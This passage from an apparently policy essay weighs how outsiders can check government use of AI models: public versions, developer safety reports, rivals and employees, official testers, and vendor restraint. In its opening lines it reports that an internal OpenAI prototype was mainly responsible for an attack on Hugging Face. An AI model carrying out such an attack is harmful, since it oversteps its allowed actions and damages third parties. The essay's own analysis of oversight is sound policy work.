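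Some models have no public version. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. Frequent updates are also a problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a sound audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

**Developers publish safety reports.** OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack was 37 pages long, and the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. Harris published nothing comparable about its simulators. A developer can also report on a version of a model that the public cannot use, if its customer agrees. But the developer may not know how an agency has set up the model, and it would have to revise the report after every significant update. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military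 AI* warns that industry leaders are gaining influence over the testing and oversight of products they profit from.

**Rivals and employees can reveal problems.** A competitor has the skill to spot a false claim and a commercial reason to publicise it, though a competitor that sells to the same department also has a reason to avoid embarrassing that department. Employees may know about versions that the public never sees, so their knowledge remains useful even when the government's model is different. If an engineer learns that an agency broke its contract, that is still worth reporting after the model is updated. However, classification limits whom the engineer can tell, and Deeks suspects that AI makes leaks a less effective check.

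**Governments employ expert testers.** Where versions of a model differ, this is the strongest of the five arguments, because official testers can examine the exact version an agency uses, read its logs and repeat the tests after each update. But they need time, and the Pentagon's rapid switch away from Anthropic may not have left them enough.

Official testers may also lack independence. The Commerce Department's centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre also had no permanent leader. As long as the centre's test reports stay unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether its tests are making government systems safer.

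**A vendor may restrain its customer.** Anthropic lost its Pentagon business because it refused to drop two limits, whereas Harris's contracts helped police hide what they were doing. Deeks includes technology companies and foreign allies among the outsiders who might restrain a secretive government. Patel doubts that AI companies will, because they are pressing agencies to adopt their products and warning against regulation.

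The companies' past conduct supports Patel. The Intercept notes that OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024 and that Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work in 2025. The Pentagon also uses several suppliers, which makes any one of them easier to replace. A vendor has the most influence before it signs a contract, because once an agency runs its own version on a closed network, the vendor may not learn about uses it would object to.
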